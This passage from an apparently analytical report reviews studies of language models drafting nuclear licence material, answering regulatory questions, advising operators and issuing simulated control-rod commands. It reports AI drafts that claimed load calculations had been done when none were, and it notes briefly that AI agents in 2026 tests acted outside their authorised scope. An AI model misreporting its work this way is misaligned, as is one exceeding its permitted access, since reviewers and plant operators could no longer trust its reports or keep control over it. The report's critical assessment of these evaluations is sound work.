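By the Wilson formula, six correct answers out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61%. When the team added the words "in psig" to the question about Braidwood, the best system got it wrong. Companies have since replaced all these models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer ones.

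Mapes and colleagues also had models draft parts of the Farley application, and the drafts contained errors. In the section on the control rod drives, AiVA wrote that updated loads were within their limits, although nobody had calculated any. It also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F where the real application has 541.1°F. Retrieval changed the figure to 553.8°F, which was still wrong. A reviewer could catch the temperature error by checking the number against its source, but would have to ask for the load calculation to discover that there wasn't one.

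The team then generated the application's whole technical attachment and measured its cosine similarity to the real one. Showing the model the matching sections of other plants' applications raised AiVA's average from 0.264 to 0.392, while retrieval made no significant difference. The report concludes that retrieval does not improve the drafts, but acknowledges that cosine similarity registers small changes poorly, such as a change to a plant-specific number, and retrieval is supposed to get those numbers right.

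### Searching NuScale's safety analysis report

Many review questions need evidence from several parts of a document. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, built a system for such questions and tested it on two chapters, 512 pages in all, of the safety analysis report for a small reactor by the US company NuScale. It works as follows:

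1. Software arranges the text as a tree of chapters, sections and paragraphs, and records which figures and tables each part mentions.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1, receives the question and the table of contents. It chooses whether to list the contents of a section, read a passage in full or search both chapters for keywords. The search uses BM25, the word-matching formula from the examination study, with triple weight for section titles.
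3. The software adds the result to a store of evidence, and the model chooses its next action in the light of everything collected so far.
4. From the second round, the model also judges whether it has enough evidence. It stops if it does, and after four rounds in any case.
5. The software turns pages with relevant figures into images, and the model writes its answer from the text and images together.

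Jeon and colleagues created 200 questions with reference answers. Three other models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) compared each answer being tested with its reference answer, and it counted as correct if at least two of them judged it correct.

| Type of question | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 70 | 51 (72.9%) |
| Comparative | 65 | 52 (80.0%) |
| Judgement, such as whether a design meets a rule | 65 | 60 (92.3%) |
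| **All** | **200** | **163 (81.5%)** |

The third step appears to matter most. A version with the same tree and tools that chose each action using only the question and the latest result scored 43.5%. RAPTOR, the closest established method, prepares summaries of the document in advance and scored 75.5%, six points below the full system. That gap could be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for the full system's score runs from about 75.5% to 86.3%.

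The high score on judgement questions is misleading. The right answer to 98% of them is "yes", because the NRC had already certified the design. A program that always answered "yes" would get about 64 of the 65 verdicts right. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but still justify the system's cost by citing its 94.3% score on judgement questions that span both chapters. The test cannot show whether the system would notice a design that breaks a rule, which is what a safety reviewer most needs to do.

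An optional module labels the relationships between pieces of evidence, such as whether a design "satisfies" or "violates" a requirement. It nearly tripled the cost, from $0.076 to $0.215 per question, without improving accuracy. Jeon and colleagues keep it because they believe the labels provide the traceability that Appendix B requires. Three of the 7,391 labels were "violates". Two concerned equipment that the earthquake requirement did not apply to, and the third marked a design that met a standard only in part. Jeon and colleagues point out that "does not apply" and "is not satisfied" have different consequences for a licence, yet the module used one label for both. Because a language model wrote the labels, a reviewer would have to check them like any other model output.

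### How a 19% error rate became 4.5%

Jeon and colleagues report a score of 81.5% on 200 questions, which means 37 errors, but they analyse 38, probably because they ran the test twice. With the labelling module, the system scored 81.0%, which gives 38 errors. The paper's main faithfulness score, 0.93, also comes from that run, while the run that scored 81.5% had a faithfulness score of 0.897. The abstract therefore combines the better figure from each version.

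The reported failure rate depends on how Jeon and colleagues classified the 38 errors. They sorted them by two automatic scores. Faithfulness estimates how much of an answer the retrieved text supports, and context recall estimates how much of the reference answer appears in that text. The 29 errors that scored at least 0.8 on both went into a category called "expression / reasoning". The researchers then treated all 29 as wording mismatches and divided the remaining nine errors by 200 to get a failure rate of 4.5%. They report no check of the 29 answers by a nuclear engineer.

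Some of the 29 were probably correct. In the paper's example, the reference answer gives the volume of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, as 578 cubic feet. The system gave the same figure and added the volume of one part of the tank, and the judges marked it wrong. But a wrong answer can still get two high scores. Suppose a question asks for a design pressure, the retrieved page gives both the design and the operating pressure, and the model reports the operating one. Both scores are high because the page supports the model's answer and contains the reference answer. In the Everstar draft, the software had trouble with a similar distinction.

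If a share w of the 29 answers were real errors, the failure rate would be

(9 + 29w) / 200,

which runs from 4.5% when w is 0 to 19% when w is 1. An engineer who read the 29 answers could settle the matter, probably within a day.

The automatic scores also cast doubt on a different 38 answers, which the judges had marked correct. The retrieved text did not contain enough to support them, so the model had probably drawn on its training. Jeon and colleagues recommend verifying such answers separately. Subtracting them from the 162 correct answers leaves 124, or 62%. For a reviewer who must trace every answer to the document, this figure is more useful than the 95.5% implied by the claimed failure rate.

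The model's own judgement of when it had enough evidence was also unreliable. It stopped early on 69 questions and got ten of them wrong. The paper calls this mechanism well calibrated because accuracy was higher after an early stop (85.5%) than after all four rounds (78.3%). But that difference could be due to chance, and easy questions tend to need fewer rounds.

### Experts review a model's analysis

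Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task, such as isolating a leak in time. The results go into the plant's risk calculations. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 write such an analysis and asked two experts in the method to review it.

The researchers first had the model invent two accidents in which a tube breaks inside a steam generator, letting reactor coolant leak into the steam system. One was straightforward, and the other added equipment failures and a smaller crew. The model then analysed both with IDHEAS-ECA, a method the NRC developed. The researchers gave the model no plant documents or procedures.

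Hildebrandt and Arigi found the accidents technically coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings, though some settings may have come from different plants. The analysis was much weaker. It left out the narrative of events, the timeline and the breakdown of the operators' tasks, all of which IDHEAS-ECA requires before anyone identifies errors. It also mixed in terms from other methods and treated favourable conditions as improving performance, although in IDHEAS-ECA a condition can only leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

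The model listed six ways the crew could fail. According to the experts, four of them (failing to cool the reactor, to lower its pressure, to stop the steam generator overfilling and to stop emergency injection) belong together as one event, because operators carry out these actions in a repeating cycle. Counting them separately can change the calculated risk. If each of the four had an independent 1% chance of failure, and failing at any one counted as failure, the total would be about 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single event.

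The analysis also named "dominant failure modes" without calculating any probabilities. AiVA's draft for Farley had the same fault, reporting on loads that nobody had calculated. Both texts presented conclusions in the usual place and form without the work that should have produced them.

The trial covered one model and two related accidents, and no human analyst did the same task for comparison. Giving the model the method's manual might have corrected much of the terminology, but Hildebrandt and Arigi did not test this. They think models could help prepare scenarios and early drafts, but consider this analysis unsuitable for safety-critical work. The experts found the faults because they knew the method well. An engineer who knew steam generators but not IDHEAS-ECA might have accepted the analysis because its scenarios were realistic.

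### Software agents for the applicant and the regulator

When NRC reviewers need information that an application lacks, they send the applicant a formal request for additional information. In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories propose that software agents built on language models handle much of this exchange.

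Under the protocol, each side's agents can search that side's private documents. Every message between the two sides carries a digital signature and goes into a permanent shared record. The regulator's agent starts with an informal question, and the applicant's agent looks up the answer. If the replies reveal a serious gap, the regulator's agent drafts a formal request, which a named official must sign before it goes out. Officials can watch the whole exchange and step in at any time.

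The team demonstrated the protocol on a hypothetical application for fault-detection software on a sodium test loop, with its own agents acting for both the applicant and the regulator. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked how often the software would raise false alarms or miss faults, then followed up once, and the matter closed in under two minutes. In another, the applicant's agent said that test reports were incomplete, and the regulator's agent drafted a formal request.

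The closed exchange contains an apparent mistake. The applicant's agent gave a false alarm probability of 1%, a window of 100 samples and one sample per second, and said this would produce less than one false alarm a day. A day has 864 such windows, so if the software makes one decision per window, a 1% probability means about nine false alarms a day. The regulator's agent did not question the claim. The protocol requires an official's signature only for binding acts such as a formal request, so no one is required to check for questions the agent failed to ask.

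For its real data, the paper used a language model to sort 1,236 documents on advanced reactors from the NRC's public files. About 69% were responses to formal requests, and 95% showed no "blocking issue", such as waiting for a supplier's data. Dave and colleagues take the 95% figure as a sign that many requests were simple clarifications. This doesn't follow, because a response can require weeks of new engineering analysis even when it doesn't depend on anyone outside. In the same sorting, the responses most often led to further analysis or revised sections.

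The projected savings come from a cost model that assumes 4,000 requests, averaging 89 working hours each at $250 an hour, or about $89 million for a full design review. The protocol would cut the cost to between $21 million and $44 million and the time from 42 months to 15. If each side used its own AI tools without a shared protocol, the review would cost $54 million to $74 million and take 21 months.

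These results depend on the researchers' own estimates of how much work the software can take over. In their cautious scenario, software replaces 53% of the labour on complex requests with the protocol and 25% without it. The calculation therefore assumes most of the protocol's advantage over separate tools, and the demonstration did not measure it.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

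An independent reviewer adds protection because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same sentence, but language models with similar training may often do so. The same problem occurs in hardware, where one cause, such as a batch of bad seals, can disable two pumps at once. Nuclear engineers often describe it with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that also affect an identical one.

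The same reasoning works for text. Suppose a writer gets a fraction e of statements wrong. A share β of those errors has a cause that also misleads the reviewer, who therefore misses all of them. The reviewer misses a fraction m of the rest. The fraction of statements that are wrong after review is

U = e[β + (1 − β)m].

If one statement in 100 is wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of errors, one statement in 1,000 is still wrong after review. If 30% of the errors have a cause that the reviewer shares, and it therefore misses all of them, the figure rises to 3.7 in 1,000. Cutting the reviewer's miss rate for the other errors to 5% lowers this only to about 3.4, while removing the shared causes would lower it to 1.

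The containment pressures in the Idaho test give a small example of the effect. o1-pro got four of the six wrong, and AiVA gave the same wrong numbers for three of those four (12 psig for Catawba and 50 psig for both Millstone units). If AiVA had reviewed o1-pro's answers, it would have caught only the Farley error, and it would have objected to the correct figure for Braidwood. o3-mini-high would have objected to all six answers, including the two correct ones, so a person would have had to look up every figure. Six questions are far too few to estimate β, but they show that agreement between two models can be weak evidence that either is right.

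A licensee can reduce the errors shared by the writing and reviewing models by using another company's model for review, though developers train their models on much of the same public text. Shared errors can also come from the document store, so the reviewing system should find its evidence separately, without seeing which pages the writer used. For numerical limits, ordinary software can compare each value with a controlled database. This avoids the language model's errors, provided that somebody keeps the database correct.

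The overlap would be harder to manage if applicants and regulators both used agents. Each side would choose its own model, perhaps without knowing the other's choice, and only a few companies make the most capable models. An error shared by both models could get past both the applicant's checks and the regulator's questions.

### Models as judges of safety cases

Several of these studies already rely on models to judge answers. Llama graded the answers in the Idaho test, and a panel of three models graded the answers about NuScale. OpenAI made two of the panel's models and also the model that answered, so two related judges could outvote the third. The panel's verdicts matched the automatic scores on only about two-thirds of the answers.

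Those judges compared short answers with a reference, which is easier than judging a safety case, where there is no reference answer. The judge of a safety case must decide whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the case omits a way the plant could fail. Graydon and Lehman's NASA review found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the automation, so a licensee would have little basis for reducing human review just because a model had approved a case.

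Researchers could use the NRC's files to test models properly. NuScale's original design review produced more than 4,000 requests for additional information, according to Dave and colleagues. Each request marks a place where a human reviewer thought the application was unclear or incomplete. Researchers could give a model the application as NuScale first submitted it, count how many of those gaps the model found, and ask specialists whether its other objections had merit. They would have to check that the model had not memorised the NRC's questions, since many are public.

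## Experiments with advisory and virtual operators

Researchers have also tested language models on control-room operators' tasks, using simulators, laboratory rigs and typed prompts. The experiments differ most in how much authority the model has. In some, it only explains another program's diagnosis in words, while in one it chooses how far to move a reactor's control rods.

### Explaining a diagnosis

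In an early experiment, Argonne National Laboratory gave a language model very little authority. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a physics-based fault-finding tool. PRO-AID finds the fault, and GPT-4 explains it to the operator.

PRO-AID contains equations that a healthy system must satisfy. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat that the hot stream loses should equal the heat that the cold stream gains. In simplified form, the software calculates

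r = m₁c(T₁,in − T₁,out) − m₂c(T₂,out − T₂,in),

where m₁ and m₂ are the flow rates of the hot and cold streams, c is the fluid's heat capacity and the Ts are temperatures. The result r, called a residual, stays near zero while the exchanger and its sensors work properly. One large residual does not reveal which part has failed, but different faults disturb different sets of residuals, so the pattern can identify the fault. Where the plant lacks a sensor, PRO-AID calculates a "virtual" reading from the others.

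A program called the symbolic engine sits between PRO-AID and GPT-4. It stores the links between residuals, sensors, components and faults, and selects what to send to GPT-4, because the version used could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time. An operator can ask for the diagnosis, an analysis of one sensor's recent data, or an answer to a free-form question.

The test took place on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero in the pattern that indicates a fault in that sensor, and GPT-4 correctly reported the fault.

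GPT-4's supporting explanations were less reliable. It listed the sensors behind the five residuals but left out four virtual ones. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 named F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 but skipped F5. The system may have no F5, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4 also correctly concluded that a thermocouple was working normally, but only after writing that its readings were "becoming less consistent over time", which would suggest a fault.

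No software checks GPT-4's output, although the symbolic engine controls its input. An operator can check GPT-4's wording of a diagnosis against PRO-AID's own output, but can't do the same for the sensor analysis, because the engine only calculates the statistics and GPT-4 judges whether they look normal. The experiment covered one fault and no operators tried the system, so it provides neither an error rate nor evidence that the explanations help. Later systems also used other software for the physics, but they left more decisions to the language model.

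### Checking readings against limits

*Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (Athe, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes work at North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory on NAMAC, a system that recommends actions to the operators of a sodium-cooled reactor when coolant flow fails. NAMAC relies on neural networks trained on simulated accidents, so its advice may be wrong in conditions the simulations did not cover. Athe, Dinh and Lin used a generative AI model as the discrepancy checker, which must detect such conditions and recommend an immediate shutdown.

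One of its two rules is that every measured variable must stay within the range in the training data:

X_min ≤ x(t) ≤ X_max.

One rule sets a range of 380 to 389 °C for the sodium in one chamber below the core. The other sets an upper limit on a temperature in the core, which NAMAC has to estimate because no sensor measures it.

Athe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few pages containing these rules, which took about six minutes. They then typed in readings, without connecting the model to NAMAC or a reactor simulator. When they entered 400 °C for the lower chamber, the model correctly recommended a shutdown. In further tests, however, it gave the same alert whatever the variable or value. It also gave mostly wrong answers when they asked for the limits themselves.

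A test using only dangerous values would have found no missed alarms. Software that always recommends a shutdown would also pass such a test, but nobody could run a reactor with it, so alarm tests need many normal readings as well. The rule is a single comparison, which ordinary code performs without error, and earlier versions of the checker used conventional rules. Athe and colleagues present their work as a preliminary study and call for extensive testing before further development.

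### Asking whether it is safe to raise power

In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Texas A&M University asked a general-purpose model for advice on a planned power increase. Their rig has three connected fluid loops and uses four electric heaters, with a total power of 15.7 kW, in place of nuclear fuel. A motor moves a dummy control rod, which can affect the power only through the control software.

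The advisory system works as follows:

1. Sensors report temperatures, pressures, flows, electrical readings and the rod's position.
2. A digital twin, a simulation of the rig, predicts the conditions after the power increase. A small neural network runs the prediction about 600 times faster than real time.
3. Software writes the readings and predictions out as text and sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the operator's question. The instructions include the rig's limits of 80 °C for the coolant and 200 °C for the heaters.
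4. GPT-4o's answer appears on the operator's screen.

The design includes a route for sending commands back to the rig, but GPT-4o had no tools in the test and could only write text.

Lim and colleagues published one full question and answer. In it, the rig was idle at about 26 °C with the rod fully inserted, and the request was for 1.89 kW of notional electric power. The twin predicted that this would need 5.33 kW of heating and bring the coolant to about 38 °C and the heaters to about 90 °C. GPT-4o advised moving the rod gradually to the twin's predicted position and concluded that the rig could meet the demand safely. Both predicted temperatures were far below their limits, so the conclusion was reasonable.

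The rest of the answer had problems. GPT-4o compared the idle rig with the predictions for after the increase, so it described the heaters as "not operating at the required power level". They were off because nobody had yet asked for power. In a control room, that description could lead operators to search for a fault that doesn't exist. GPT-4o also overlooked a small inconsistency in its input, which listed 35.78 volts and 0.72 amps but a total power of 0.00 kW, when the system's own formula gives 0.03 kW. The difference was harmless here, but a useful adviser should notice inconsistent readings.

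Lim and colleagues praise the model for recommending power steps of 5% with 30-second holds and a pause at 80% rod position, but the published answer contains none of this. They may have been describing another run. They also report that GPT-4o flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but they do not give the number of attempts or any of the responses. A licensee assessing a similar product should ask for complete transcripts.

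GPT-4o's forecast mostly repeated the twin's, so it carried over the twin's errors. For the same power increase, the twin's estimate of electric power was 42% too low, and most of its temperatures were 2 to 4 °C too low. The real heater is therefore hotter than predicted and closer to its overheating limit, although Lim and colleagues call the temperature error conservative and say it adds to the safety margin. A few degrees don't matter when the heaters are 110 °C below their limit, but an operator working close to a limit could receive a confident answer with no sign of the error.

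### Supporting procedures under limits

In a digital control room, operators find readings and work valves by clicking through screens. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe a system from Tsinghua University that would guide them through procedures in such a room. It has four parts:

- A program matches each step of the written procedure to positions on the screens.
- A simulated operator estimates how long the steps will take and where a person might get lost. It uses ACT-R, an established computer model of human perception, memory and movement, and a language model writes its code.
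- A language-model system called KRAIL estimates the chance of a mental error, using the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method.
- A "safety gate" combines these estimates into one risk figure and compares it with a threshold.

The gate may let the system help with minor navigation when the risk is low. If the risk is high, the system can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action.

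The time estimate is the easiest part to examine. Following NRC guidance, Xiao and colleagues assume that the time a task needs has a lognormal distribution with a spread of σ = 0.28. If the median time is m and the operator has a fixed time t, the chance of running out of time is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the simulated operator needs a median of 100 seconds and 150 seconds are available. P is then about 7%. If real operators need a median of 130 seconds, P is about 30%. A modest error in the simulated operator could therefore put the risk on the wrong side of the gate's threshold.

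Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students in nuclear science, rather than licensed operators, for the test. They trained the students on a full-scale simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design, and rewarded them for working quickly through a shutdown procedure. A later passage in the paper mentions six participants. That may be the correct number, because each person spent 20 to 40 minutes on the task and the total was about three hours, whereas three people would have taken at most two hours.

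Xiao and colleagues report that the simulated operator's times agreed closely with the students' mouse records, but do not say how large the differences were. The students marked each step on a card before and after doing it, which prevented them from skipping any. The trial therefore could not show whether NuHF-Claw would detect a skipped step, which is one of the more useful things a procedure assistant could do.

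Even less evidence supports the gate, which is best regarded as an untested design. In their summary, Xiao and colleagues present the simulator trial as demonstrating that the system can constrain unsafe recommendations. However, they do not give the threshold or say how many recommendations the system made, how many the gate blocked and how many unsafe ones it let through.

Several features of that design need testing. KRAIL can take up to 150 seconds to assess a situation, so the gate may act on an estimate that is more than two minutes old. Xiao and colleagues list faster responses as future work. KRAIL also uses the NRC method that Claude applied badly in Hildebrandt and Arigi's trial. Unlike Claude, it has a knowledge base, but the gate still depends partly on a language model to determine how far to restrict the system.

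The gate also requires approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator has the least attention to spare. An operator facing several alarms might approve a suggestion just to clear the screen. Trials with working crews could measure how often this happens, and Xiao and colleagues plan to run them.

### Choosing control rod movements

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) let a language model issue control commands, though only to a simulator. Two of the team, Lee and Alam, also worked on the operator examination study. The team used SmolLM2, an open model with 360 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the local models that Idaho tried on licence documents. Training took six hours on one consumer graphics card, so a plant could easily run such a model on site.

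The simulator, KOMODO, represents a pressurised water reactor with two banks of control rods. Rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers the power. The model receives the starting power and a target up to 50% away, then writes a position, a start time and a speed for each bank. KOMODO calculates the reactor's response and returns the final power.

Lee and colleagues call this test "closed-loop" because they use the simulator to judge the outcome, although the model issues only one command and cannot adjust it. Control engineers normally use the term for a controller that keeps measuring the result and correcting its action.

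Training had two stages. The model first learned the form of valid rod commands without any power figures, then learned by low-rank adaptation to match commands to power changes. A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in only 0.3% of runs. Lee and colleagues trained the full version on three amounts of simulated data and tested each result in 2,000 runs:

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
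|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

For comparison, a formula that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change came within 5% in 40.7% of runs. A version with a separate setting for each of six kinds of change reached 75.8%, succeeding in every run for four of them and doing badly mainly on large reductions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that modern controllers usually outperform the simple formula and are still working on a comparison with such controllers.

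The 5% band is wide for small changes. If the target is 97% of the starting power, software that does nothing ends about 3% from the target and passes. Even so, the best model succeeded in only 86% of changes smaller than 10%, compared with 100% of larger ones.

The best model missed the 5% band in 53 runs, and 52 of those misses came from the 75 commands that moved both banks at the same time. All the misses were on small changes, while every medium and large change succeeded, so the model seems to have sometimes chosen a difficult command for an easy task. This seems to conflict with the interpretation by Lee and colleagues, who say the model uses two-bank commands as a specialised tool, sparingly and only when simpler movements will not work, as an experienced operator would.

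The model moved only the second bank in 76% of runs, although only about 30% of the training examples did so. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had worked out which method was most reliable. The preference probably has another cause, because the version trained on 1,000 examples had the same preference, at 78%, yet missed the 5% band in most of its runs. The simulator's scores also played no part in training. A safety case therefore could not use the preference as evidence that the model avoids risky commands.

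**How large the errors were.** The paper gives conflicting figures for the worst errors. In one passage the largest error is under 2%, and in another the 99th percentile is 7.22%. The first figure cannot be right, because 53 runs missed by more than 5%. No run missed by more than 10%. With no such failures in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015,

or about one command in 670. This limit applies only to commands drawn from the same range of cases.

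Large errors returned when the starting conditions changed. In the main test, the first bank always began at step 180 and the second at step 100. Lee and colleagues trained another model on this arrangement and its mirror image. It came within 5% in 99.6% of runs from the original positions and in 90.3% from the mirrored ones. From the mirrored positions, about 36 of 2,000 runs missed by more than 10%, and the worst missed by 21.2%. The researchers attribute this to the first bank controlling six rod assemblies and the second only four, which gives each step of the first a larger effect. That is plausible, but the model made these errors even after training on both arrangements.

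The main test was simpler than operating a real plant. The KOMODO simulator began every run from the same normal condition and carried out each command exactly. The test had no faulty sensors or sticking rods, and it left out other ways of controlling a reactor, such as changing the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant. The scoring counted only the final power, so a run could pass even if the power had gone well beyond the target on the way. It also left out technical specifications, so a "successful" command could have broken the plant's licence.

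Results were better on a second simulator, PyRK, with more than 94% of runs within 1% of the target. However, PyRK uses simpler physics and needs only two control numbers, and the researchers retrained the model for it. The result suggests that the training method can work on another simulator, but it provides little evidence about whether a model trained on a simulator could control a real reactor.

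Lee and colleagues state that their results do not establish that the model is safe to use in a plant. They see it as one component behind other checks. In one arrangement they suggest, the model would propose several commands, a simulator would test them, and an operator would choose one, which would make the model an adviser again. Simulation could catch many of the misses that the researchers found if the simulator matched the plant closely enough.

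### Where a wrong output stops

No licensed operators tested any of these systems, and no model controlled real equipment. The system that acts rather than advises has by far the most test runs, partly because software can score a final power level, while people have to judge whether advice is sound.

| What the model does | System | Test | Next check on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a diagnosis | PRO-AID with GPT-4 | One sensor fault on a sodium loop | The physics tool's own diagnosis |
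| Raises an alarm | Discrepancy checker for NAMAC | Typed readings | The operator |
| Advises on a power increase | Texas A&M rig with GPT-4o | One published answer | The operator |
| Guides a procedure | NuHF-Claw | Three or six students on a simulator | The safety gate, then the operator |
| Issues rod commands | SmolLM2 with KOMODO | 2,000 simulator runs for each version | Automatic limits |

Under Adelard's autonomy table, all but the last would have a low relative risk, because a human operator still has to act. How much protection the operator provides depends on what else they can see, as one invented alarm illustrates.

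Suppose a thermocouple at a reactor's coolant outlet reads 10 °C too high, like the one in Argonne's test, and sets off a high-temperature alarm even though the coolant is at its normal temperature. The crew should compare the reading with other sensors, declare the thermocouple faulty and leave the reactor's power unchanged. But suppose the language model misdiagnoses the sensor fault as overheating coolant.

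In an explaining system, the physics tool identifies the faulty thermocouple, but the model writes that the coolant is too hot. The model's sentence changes nothing in the plant, and the operator can see the disagreement if the screen shows both outputs. Removing the tool's output to simplify the screen would also remove this check.

In an advisory system with no separate diagnosis, the model recommends cutting power by 10%, and the operator has to check the other thermocouples before accepting. An unnecessary cut mainly reduces electricity output. A sensor that read 10 °C too low would be more dangerous, because no alarm would sound and the model might advise that power could be raised. A gate like NuHF-Claw's might require approval, but it estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake and doesn't check whether the advice is correct.

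In an acting system, the model turns the 10% cut into rod positions, and the rods start to move. The command passes a check on the permitted range. It also passes a trial run in a simulator, because it does lower the power by 10% and the simulation can't show that the cut was unnecessary. The interlocks and the automatic shutdown system can stop a dangerous command, but a modest reduction breaks none of their limits, so a wrong command of this kind can go through. The operator may first learn of the mistake from the falling power.

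In 2026 tests, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope, so a plant should assume that a model may use any write access it has, even if its instructions forbid it. Systems that only explain or advise do not need this access, and a one-way link would block it. A virtual operator would need write access, so designers would have to enforce its limits in separate equipment that the model cannot change.

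## What records of daily use show

Many US nuclear companies already use AI tools in ordinary work, but few have measured the results. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations* counts more than 60 uses at over ten US operators, ranging from pilots to production tools. About 60% are in active use with no measured operating benefit. The count includes AI systems that are not language models, such as software that optimises reactor cores and their fuel. ScottMadden, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, found the strongest evidence of lasting value among these systems.

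Reactor developers use AI too. TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and its founder, Bill Gates, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to speed up paperwork such as NRC permits. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) quotes the remark but doesn't report how many mistakes the AI found or missed.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon and beyond

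In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that it was installing its Neutron software at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The company says this was the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. Tech Brew's *California nuclear power plant taps generative AI in industry first* describes Neutron as a retrieval system that cites the source documents for its answers. Its FERMI embedding models were trained on NRC documents in a project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

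The Neutron software at Diablo Canyon runs on the plant's own servers and covers more than 2 billion pages, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That would be nearly 40 times the 53 million NRC pages used to train FERMI, so the figure may be too high. TecnoAndroid's *Neutron, l’AI che snellisce la burocrazia nelle centrali nucleari* reports that staff used to spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents and that this time has fallen drastically, but it gives no current figure.

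Atomic Canyon launched a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), in August 2026. It worked on NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates US plants; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions using NRC guides and the three organisations' standards and reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches for past events at other plants by meaning instead of keyword.

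Published descriptions of Neutron and NIVA mention only documents and records as sources. None describes a link to a reactor's instruments or controls, so both would count as informative systems in Adelard's autonomy table. Atomic Canyon intends to start a pilot of a troubleshooting assistant by the end of 2026. The assistant would suggest which part of a machine may have failed, which would make it an advisory system.

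Every NIVA answer includes citations that staff can check. Checking them can help an engineer catch a false statement, but not a relevant document that the search missed. Suppose an engineer responsible for a leaking pump asks about past seal failures. NIVA lists five events but omits a sixth, in which hot water softened the same type of seal. The engineer finds all five citations accurate and approves the seal. To judge how likely such an omission is, a plant would need to know NIVA's recall, which is the share of relevant documents it finds.

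Neither Atomic Canyon nor its partners appear to have published a recall figure. Plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch, and Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the early users. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that the three industry organisations helped develop and validate NIVA. Their validation would be more convincing if they published the method and results, especially since they helped make the product. The benchmark that Atomic Canyon promised with Idaho National Laboratory could have supplied some of this evidence.

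Nuclear Engineering International also claims that field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or hallucinations, but it does not report how many questions were asked or how many errors occurred. The claim concerns FERMI, which finds passages but does not write the answers. Good retrieval makes hallucination less likely, but the language model that writes the answer can still misstate a passage.

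In Sweden and Finland, Sütfeld and Thore reviewed the nuclear companies' AI projects and proposed a pilot of a similar search system.

### Nuclearn's sorting of condition reports

Nuclearn, a company founded in 2021 by two former nuclear plant employees, sells software that ranks condition reports and sends them to the right department. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent told Latitude Media that each plant needs its own trained model, because plants run their corrective action programmes differently. The company says more than 65 reactors worldwide use its platform.

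The most specific figures come from SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn. Its *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* says that, in one case, two Nuclearn tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports and saved engineers over 5,600 hours. SJF Ventures does not name the plant or give the period, and neither Nuclearn nor any plant appears to have published its own account of the case.

Dividing 5,600 hours by about 33,000 automated reports gives about ten minutes per report, which may be an assumption rather than a measurement. *Backlogs are risk*, on Nuclearn's website, estimates savings by assuming that a plant receives 40 reports a day, that each takes 15 minutes to sort by hand, and that the software handles half of them. Those assumptions give about 1,800 hours a year, before subtracting any time staff spend checking the software.

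Even an exact count of the hours saved would not measure safety. If one in every 1,000 of the 33,000 automatic decisions had put a significant defect, such as the leaking pump seal, in the lowest class, the plant would have missed 33 significant defects. It would still have saved 5,600 hours, the same as if the software had missed none.

SJF Ventures claims "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support" without defining it. If it means that 99.95% of the automatic decisions were right, about 17 were wrong, and the consequences depend on which 17. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the important cases are rare. One of the two tools assesses reports under the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation under which engineers look for failures that stop important equipment from doing its job. If one report in 2,000 described such a failure, software that always answered "no failure" would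 be 99.95% accurate but would miss every failure.

### How a plant decides what to automate

Nuclearn's founders explained the method in EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which the company wrote under contract. The software learns from a plant's past reports and gives each new decision a confidence between 0 and 1. The plant automates decisions with a confidence above a threshold and leaves the rest to people. Lowering the threshold automates more reports but allows more errors.

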